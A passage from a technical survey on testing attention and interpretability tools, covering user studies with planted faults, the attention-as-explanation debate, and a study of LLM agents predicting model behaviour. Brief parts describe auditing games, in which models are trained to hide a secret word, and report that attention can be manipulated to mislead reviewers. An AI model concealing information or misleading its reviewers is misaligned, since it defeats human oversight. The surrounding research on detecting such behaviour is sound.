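Some recent experiments come close to the design that attention tools need. In *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining* (2025), computer science graduate students took part in six debugging sessions with image models that base their answers on recognisable concepts. The students marked which concepts were spurious, much as workers judged word clouds in FIND.

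*Beyond the Traceback* (2026) included a comparison group, but its participants debugged Python programs instead of models. They received either the standard error message or one of two kinds of explanation written by a language model. Participants saw benefits in the explanations, but the explanations did not reliably lead to more fixes, faster fixes or fewer attempts.

### Are planted faults too easy?

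The main objection to these experiments is that planted faults are simpler than natural ones. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni report the criticism that debugging tests are often too easy or unrealistic, because simple text processing could remove many of the faults. For example, a developer could delete punctuation and names from the newsgroup posts without looking at an explanation. Natural faults may be rare, depend on several words at once, or be partly useful, like the features that combined gender with abuse.

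The objection applies mainly when users find the fault. Even if 90 percent of users find that a model relies on the word "movie", they may miss a subtler fault. But if most users miss the reliance on "movie", there is little reason to expect them to do better with harder faults of the same kind. However, natural faults are not always harder to find. A specialist may know that classifiers often confuse gender with occupation and check for this immediately, but have no reason to suspect a random word.

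Experimenters can also make the task more realistic by not telling participants what to look for. In a 2022 experiment, Adebayo and colleagues randomly divided 200 people into two groups and told only one group about possible cues. Both groups rated dog-breed classifiers from 1 to 5, with one of three kinds of explanation or with predictions alone.

| Median rating of the faulty model | Not told about possible cues | Told about possible cues |
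|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 |
| Heatmap (SmoothGrad) | 3 | 3 |
| Influential training examples | 3 | 3 |
| Concept scores (TCAV) | 3 | 2 |

Adebayo and colleagues conclude that none of the explanations worked for people who did not know about the cue. Their ratings were a point lower than with predictions alone, so the explanations may have raised some doubt, but the median of 3 was only the middle of the scale, not a rejection. Among people who did know about the cue, only those with concept scores rejected the model. Telling participants about a planted cue can therefore make a tool look better than it would be in practice, though here it made a difference with only one type of explanation.

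The researchers also found that heatmaps often highlighted a cue when the model did not rely on it. In an experiment with only faulty models, highlighting the cue would count as a success. This is another reason to include sound models, particularly when testing attention displays, where a large weight need not affect the answer.

Another reply to the objection is to use natural faults and confirm them by experiment. Pezeshkpour, Singh and colleagues studied a BERT classifier of film reviews, some of which contain a numerical rating such as "8/10" (*Combining Feature and Instance Attribution to Detect Artifacts*, 2021). When they replaced the ratings in 100 test reviews with the opposite extreme, 38 percent of the predictions changed, so the model was clearly using the ratings. They then compared ways of alerting a user to this. A standard method that scores the words of a review placed a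 number among its top five words for 78 percent of the reviews. The best of the methods that also used influential training examples did so for 99 percent.

They also ran a small user study, in which people found such faults more effectively with both kinds of information than with either alone. Neither kind used attention weights, but researchers could use the same reviews to test an attention display.

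Natural faults make scoring harder because a model may have several and the experimenters may know of only one. A participant who names a different fault may still be right. Pezeshkpour and colleagues recommend checking each suspected cue by changing it in the test data and seeing whether the model's output changes. Experimenters could apply the same check to all participants' answers and give credit for real faults that nobody had anticipated.

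One experiment can also use both planted and natural faults. If a tool helps people find a planted cue but not a confirmed natural one, the experimenters learn about the tool's limits. They can also vary the share of texts that contain the planted cue, from half to 3 percent, to find out how rare a fault can be before users miss it. Automated agents that search for planted behaviours could run many more such trials, but their success would not show that people could find the same faults.

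## Tests without human users

Researchers can test some aspects of an attention visualisation without recruiting anyone. They can change a model's attention weights to see whether the weights affect its output. They can also put a language model in the user's place and measure whether a tool helps it predict another model's behaviour.

### One output from different weights

An attention head outputs a weighted sum, and different weights can give the same sum. Suppose three tokens have the values 1, 1 and 0. (Real values are vectors, but single numbers are enough to show the problem.) With weights of 0.7, 0.1 and 0.2, the output is

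0.7 × 1 + 0.1 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.8

With weights of 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2, it is

0.1 × 1 + 0.7 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.8

A heatmap would highlight the first token in one case and the second token in the other, although the model's answer would be the same. Moving weight between these two tokens doesn't change the output because they have the same value, but moving it to the third token does. For example, weights of 0.2, 0.1 and 0.7 give an output of only 0.3. The heatmap doesn't show the values, so a user can't tell from it whether a shift in weight changes the output.

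### Jain and Wallace's experiments

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, investigated how often this happens in trained models. They argued that attention weights should have two properties if they explain a prediction faithfully:

- **Agreement:** the weights should correlate with other measures of how much each word matters.
- **Sensitivity:** different weights should produce a different prediction. If they do not, they are an equally plausible explanation of the same answer.

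Most of the models were bidirectional LSTMs, an older kind of network that reads a text word by word in both directions. A single attention layer then combined the network's internal states, one per word, into an answer. For comparison, Jain and Wallace tested simpler models that processed each word separately before the attention layer. The tasks included natural language inference, answering questions about a text, and classifying film reviews, news articles and hospital discharge summaries.

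To test agreement, they used two other measures of importance. One was the gradient, which the saliency map in T3-Vis also used. The other was the change in the prediction when they left the word out. They compared the rankings with Kendall's tau:

tau = (pairs of words in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

Four words form six pairs, so if two measures order four pairs the same way and two the opposite way, tau is (4 − 2) / 6, or about 0.33. The average correlation between attention and gradients ranged from 0.08 to 0.47 for the LSTMs, depending on the task and class, and from 0.48 to 0.84 for the simpler models. Jain and Wallace suspect that the LSTM causes the difference. Its state for one word can contain information about all the others, so a large weight on "waste" may draw on much more than that word.

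To test sensitivity, they shuffled the weights for each text 100 times and recorded the median change in the prediction. The change was often small, even when the original weights were concentrated on a few words. They then searched for weights that were as different as possible from the originals but changed the prediction by no more than 0.01, or 0.05 for question answering. They measured the difference between sets of weights with Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical sets and about 0.69 for sets with no overlap. (The two sets that gave 0.8 have a divergence of about 0.25.) For many texts, they found weights whose divergence from the originals was close to the maximum. In one negative film review, the model attended strongly to "waste", but alternative weights that emphasised "was" gave practically the same prediction.

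The main exception was the diabetes task. When the model predicted that a patient had diabetes, changing the weights usually changed the prediction, probably because a few words in the record were decisive. If one token has a value of 1 and all the others have 0, the output equals the weight on that token.

Jain and Wallace acknowledge that gradients and word removal do not provide correct answers for judging attention, and that ranking many irrelevant words could add noise to the correlations. They also acknowledge that a trained attention layer might be unlikely to produce the alternative weights they found, a possibility that became central to the dispute.

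### Wiegreffe and Pinter's reply

In *Attention is not not Explanation*, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) accept the correlation results but dispute the conclusion from the alternative weights. A model computes its attention with parameters it learned together with all its others. Jain and Wallace bypassed these parameters and set the weights directly, with a new search for every text. The film reviews averaged 179 tokens, so it is unsurprising that the search could reproduce a single number by adjusting about 179 weights. Showing that a model could have reached its answers by attending elsewhere would require training a model that does so for every text.

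Wiegreffe and Pinter also argue that attention offers "an explanation; not the explanation". If a review contains both "waste" and "boring", either word could justify a negative prediction, so a heatmap that highlights one is not wrong just because another could highlight the other. Jain and Wallace had considered this possibility, but they think that in that case a model should highlight all the plausible reasons.

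Wiegreffe and Pinter's reply includes four tests, using LSTMs on tasks with two possible answers. The first checks whether a model needs attention. When they forced a model to give every word the same weight, its F1 score fell from 0.775 to 0.706 on the diabetes task, but only from 0.964 to 0.960 on a news classification task. They excluded the two news datasets from the later tests because a model that doesn't need attention is poorly suited to testing what attention explains.

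The second test measures how much attention weights vary among eight models that differ only in their random starting values. The weights were quite similar on sentences from film reviews, but on hospital records of patients without diabetes they varied so much that the alternative weights found by Jain and Wallace seem less remarkable.

For the third test, Wiegreffe and Pinter gave the LSTM's attention weights to a simpler model that saw each word without its context. If the weights were arbitrary, they should not have helped. The fourth test supplied another set of weights for the same comparison. It trained an LSTM to imitate the original model's predictions while attending as differently as possible:

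loss = difference in predictions − *λ* × difference in attention

Training minimises the loss, and a larger *λ* puts more emphasis on different attention. The table shows the simpler model's performance with each set of weights.

| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Type of anaemia | Review sentences | Full reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simpler model | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
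| Original LSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| LSTM trained to attend elsewhere | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

In all four tasks, the simpler model did better with the original LSTM's attention weights than with weights it learned itself. In three of the tasks, it did much worse with the imitator's weights. The exception was anaemia, where the imitator's attention had also stayed closer to the original. This is good evidence that trained attention contains information about which words matter to a task.

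This result is weaker evidence about why the original model made a particular prediction, because a word can be useful to a second model even if the original model attended to it and then relied on something else. The fourth test also partly supports Jain and Wallace. On all four datasets, Wiegreffe and Pinter could train a model with similar predictions and substantially different attention, although on most datasets this was much harder than the search over individual texts had suggested. They conclude that people should be cautious about using attention to find the one true explanation of a model's decision.

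Someone debugging a review classifier could therefore reasonably use a heatmap to find words worth investigating, but would still have to test them.

### The dispute and transformers

These experiments involved one attention layer on top of a recurrent network, whereas even the small GPT-2 has 144 heads that pass information to one another. In *Is Attention Explanation?*, Bibal, Cardon and colleagues (2022) reviewed the papers that followed the exchange and found that few examined models with multiple heads. Studies of BERT and GPT-2 had found heads that regularly connect grammatically related words. This helps explain how these models work in general, but the dispute is mainly about why a model gave a particular answer.

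The type of task and model also seems to matter. According to the review, Vashishth and colleagues (2019) found that attention over a single text in a recurrent classifier acts much like a gate that raises or lowers each word's influence, and does not explain the model's reasoning. In transformers, and in tasks such as translation that involve a second text, changing the learned weights made performance significantly worse. Jain and Wallace's finding that the weights often matter little may therefore not apply to transformers. However, Jain and Wallace also saw inconsistent results on question answering and inference, which involve a second text, so the type of task cannot explain all the differences.

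Brunner and colleagues (2020) separated the attention weights in a transformer into a part that affects the output and a part that does not. In the example with values of 1, 1 and 0, moving a weight of 0.6 from the first token to the second changes only the part with no effect. A tool could remove this part before drawing the heatmap so users would not look for meaning in it.

Neely and colleagues (2021) also weakened the case against attention. They compared several popular explanation methods, including LIME, on an LSTM and DistilBERT, and found that the methods agreed only slightly with each other. A low correlation between attention and one of these methods could therefore reflect a problem with either. This casts doubt on Jain and Wallace's first property, which Wiegreffe and Pinter had accepted.

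Bibal and colleagues also report evidence that developers can make a model's attention mislead the people who review it.

*Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (2026) describes the question as still contested and notes that the earlier studies mostly used classifiers. For models that generate text, it proposes redistributing some of the attention, confirming that the weights have moved, and then checking whether behaviour changes in the predicted direction.

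*Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) reports that a model's average attention was nearly the same when it failed as when it succeeded. An instruction beginning "Do not" named a target for the model to avoid. Among the cases where most failures occurred, the target's tokens received an average of 0.011 of the attention when the model failed and 0.012 when it succeeded. The words "Do not" received 0.006 either way. A user comparing heatmaps of these averages would have found nothing to explain the failures. But the averages cover all heads, so they could hide a difference in a single head.

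The 2026 review *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* says that attention displays are useful for suggesting hypotheses, but it also describes problems with the experiments that test them. Setting a head's output to zero can put the rest of the model into a state that never occurs in normal use, so the resulting errors may have little to do with the head's usual role. Replacing the output with an average reduces this problem but does not eliminate it. Another head may compensate for the missing one, and if a head has several functions, removing it disrupts all of them. Even without these problems, a result shows only that the head contributes to the behaviour, and other parts of the model may contribute as much.

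In the 2019 experiments, researchers changed attention and observed the effect on the model's answer, while the HeadVis developers observed how attention changed when they altered the input. Neither procedure tests the finished visualisation, so faults in the tool or reading errors could still mislead users. An intervention can establish that large attention weights do not cause a certain behaviour, and therefore that anyone who reads them as causes is wrong, but only a study with users can show how many people read them that way.

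### Language models in place of users

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, tested whether interpretability tools help an AI agent predict how another model will behave. None of the tools displays attention. All three interpret activations, the numbers that make up a model's internal state:

- **Activation oracles** are language models that have learned to answer questions about activations.
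- **Natural-language autoencoders** produce a written description of the activation at a chosen token.
- **Sparse autoencoders** break the activation down into features, as in DECODE, and list the most active ones with a short label for each.

The researchers first needed questions with known answers. For each of 4,714 prompts, most of them from real conversations with chatbots, they collected 30 responses from the model under study. Claude Opus 4.6 then looked for unexpected behaviour, edited the prompt and measured how often the behaviour occurred in 30 new responses. For example, when explaining a program that contained the function randomNum(max, min), Google's Gemma-3-27B gave the wrong range for the function's results in 26 of 30 responses. When Opus renamed the two inputs "a" and "b", the error occurred only once in 30, so the original names had evidently caused it.

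Each experiment became a claim that a particular edit would change the frequency of the behaviour by at least 30 percentage points. To avoid borderline cases, Karvonen and colleagues counted a claim as true only if the measured change was at least 50 points, and as false only if it was at most 15. They also removed claims with vague causes, results they could not reproduce, and edits that changed several things at once. This left 1,294 claims about Gemma, 682 of them true.

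Another model, Claude Opus 4.8, then acted as the predictor. It read the transcript and a claim and estimated the probability that the claim was true. In the other conditions, it could also use one of the tools up to five times before answering. It could not change the prompt or the activations, because that would have been much the same as running the experiment.

The score, called AUROC, is the probability that the predictor gives a randomly chosen true claim a higher estimate than a randomly chosen false one. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. Karvonen and colleagues repeated the test with predictors from OpenAI and Google, partly because Opus might have had an advantage on claims that another Opus model helped create.

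| Predictor | Transcript only | With activation oracle | With natural-language autoencoder | With sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.810 | 0.808 | 0.812 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.810 | 0.812 | 0.809 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.784 | 0.654 | 0.746 |

No tool helped any predictor do better than it did with the transcript alone, and two tools made Gemini significantly worse. The result was the same for a second model under study, Qwen3-8B, including when it wrote out its reasoning first, and for all 4,433 Gemma claims before filtering. When Karvonen and colleagues varied the number of tool calls and the number of tokens per call for Opus, each tool's score stayed between 0.012 below and 0.004 above the transcript-only score, and all the confidence intervals for these differences included zero. Another Claude model searched overnight for better prompts and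 settings for each tool and found none. These checks make it unlikely that one poor choice of settings explains the result.

### Why the tools did not help

The tools did influence the predictor, changing its yes-or-no answer on 8 to 16 percent of claims, depending on the tool and whether the claim was true. With the natural-language autoencoder, most changes were towards predicting that the edit would have no effect. Accuracy fell from 73 to 63 percent on true claims and rose from 74 to 81 percent on false ones, so the losses and gains roughly cancelled out.

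Karvonen and colleagues then examined what the autoencoder's descriptions contained. Of 479 true claims, only three had a description that explicitly identified the edited feature as the cause of the behaviour. Weaker clues appeared for 47 percent of true claims and 30 percent of false ones, but they mostly repeated information already available to the predictor in the transcript.

A relevant description can still mislead. In one example, a user asked Gemma what kinds of goals people set on the streaming site Twitch, and Gemma looked up a channel called "xqc", which the user had never mentioned. Gemma had copied the name from the default setting of an unrelated function in the prompt. The autoencoder's descriptions at "xqc" were about famous streamers, and xqc is one, so the predictor inferred that Gemma had chosen a celebrity. It lowered its estimate of the probability that changing the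 default would affect the behaviour from 0.56 to 0.32, but the change eliminated the behaviour. An attention display might have worked better by connecting the copied name to its source, but the study did not test this.

### The contrast with auditing games

In an auditing game, researchers train a model to have a hidden peculiarity and challenge an auditor to find it. The same kinds of tools had clearly helped AI auditors in such games. Karvonen and colleagues think this is because narrow training leaves conspicuous traces in the activations. For example, if a model has learned to conceal a secret word, an auditor can look at which concepts are active just before the model starts its answer. A concept that appears nowhere in the conversation is probably the secret word. Natural behaviours usually lack such a trace because their cause is in the prompt. An auditor who sees "max" and "min"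 in the activations learns nothing new and still has to work out that these names cause the error.

This account fits what the researchers found in the tools' outputs, but they did not test it by varying only how a behaviour arose. The tasks also differ in that the auditor in a game has to discover what is wrong, whereas the predictor in this study already knows the behaviour and a possible cause. A tool that is good for generating ideas could still be poor for choosing between them.

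Karvonen and colleagues doubt that this makes the tools useful for explaining a behaviour someone has already noticed. They took four published cases in which researchers had used a natural-language autoencoder to find the cause of a behaviour, and asked two older Claude models to guess the cause from only a description of the behaviour. In every case, both models included the published cause in their first three guesses in at least six of ten attempts. Four cases are not many, and a person might not guess as well as these models. Karvonen and colleagues agree that the tools can still be useful for finding hidden peculiarities or scanning large numbers of transcripts.

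Among planted faults, a decoy such as the word "movie" in film reviews is closer to the natural cases than a secret word is, because the cue is in the input. Decoys are therefore better for testing whether an attention tool helps with everyday errors.

### From agents to people

The agents' scores show whether a tool's output contains information that a capable reader can use and does not already have. For these questions, the output of these three tools appears not to. The activations may still contain such information, and better tools might extract it. The scores also don't show the best result anyone could achieve, because some edits may have effects that nobody could predict without trying them.

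A display that doesn't help an agent might still help a person. An agent reads every word of a long transcript, while a busy engineer could use the display to find the right passage. The reverse is also possible. An agent with the sparse autoencoder could receive up to 5 × 32 × 15 = 2,400 feature labels for a single claim, far more than most people would read, so a tool that worked well for an agent could still be useless to a person.

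In another experiment in the study, Karvonen and colleagues trained models to explain their own behaviour and gave the explanations to five other models, which then predicted the effects of edits. The explanations improved the predictions of the weakest models but worsened those of the strongest. They were specific and confident but often wrong, so they misled models that could already judge well from the transcript. It is unknown whether such explanations would help or harm human users, and the effect might differ between beginners and specialists.

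Agents also avoid some of the problems that attention visualisations create for people. If an agent receives the weights as a list of numbers, the test cannot detect overlapping lines, unclear colours or a missing legend. An agent that receives the picture may still misread it differently from a person. The scores also cannot show whether people would trust a model more after seeing a detailed but uninformative display, as they did in the bar exam experiment.

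DECODE's developers warned that language models which judge each other's work may share biases. The study handles this risk well by basing its correct answers on measured changes in behaviour. However, a language model still decided whether each response showed the behaviour, so some shared errors remain possible.

Tests without human users are attractive mainly because they are cheap. Each investigation for the evaluation cost about $1.90 in Opus fees, so one run of more than 1,700 cost roughly $3,300. A developer could use the same claims to compare three agents: one that sees only the transcript, one that also sees attention weights, and one that sees the weights shuffled between words. If the agent with the real weights did no better than the one with shuffled weights, the developer would have a reason to examine the tool before taking up specialists' time. If it did better, the developer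 could give people a sample of the claims with the actual display to find out whether they benefit as much as the agent did.
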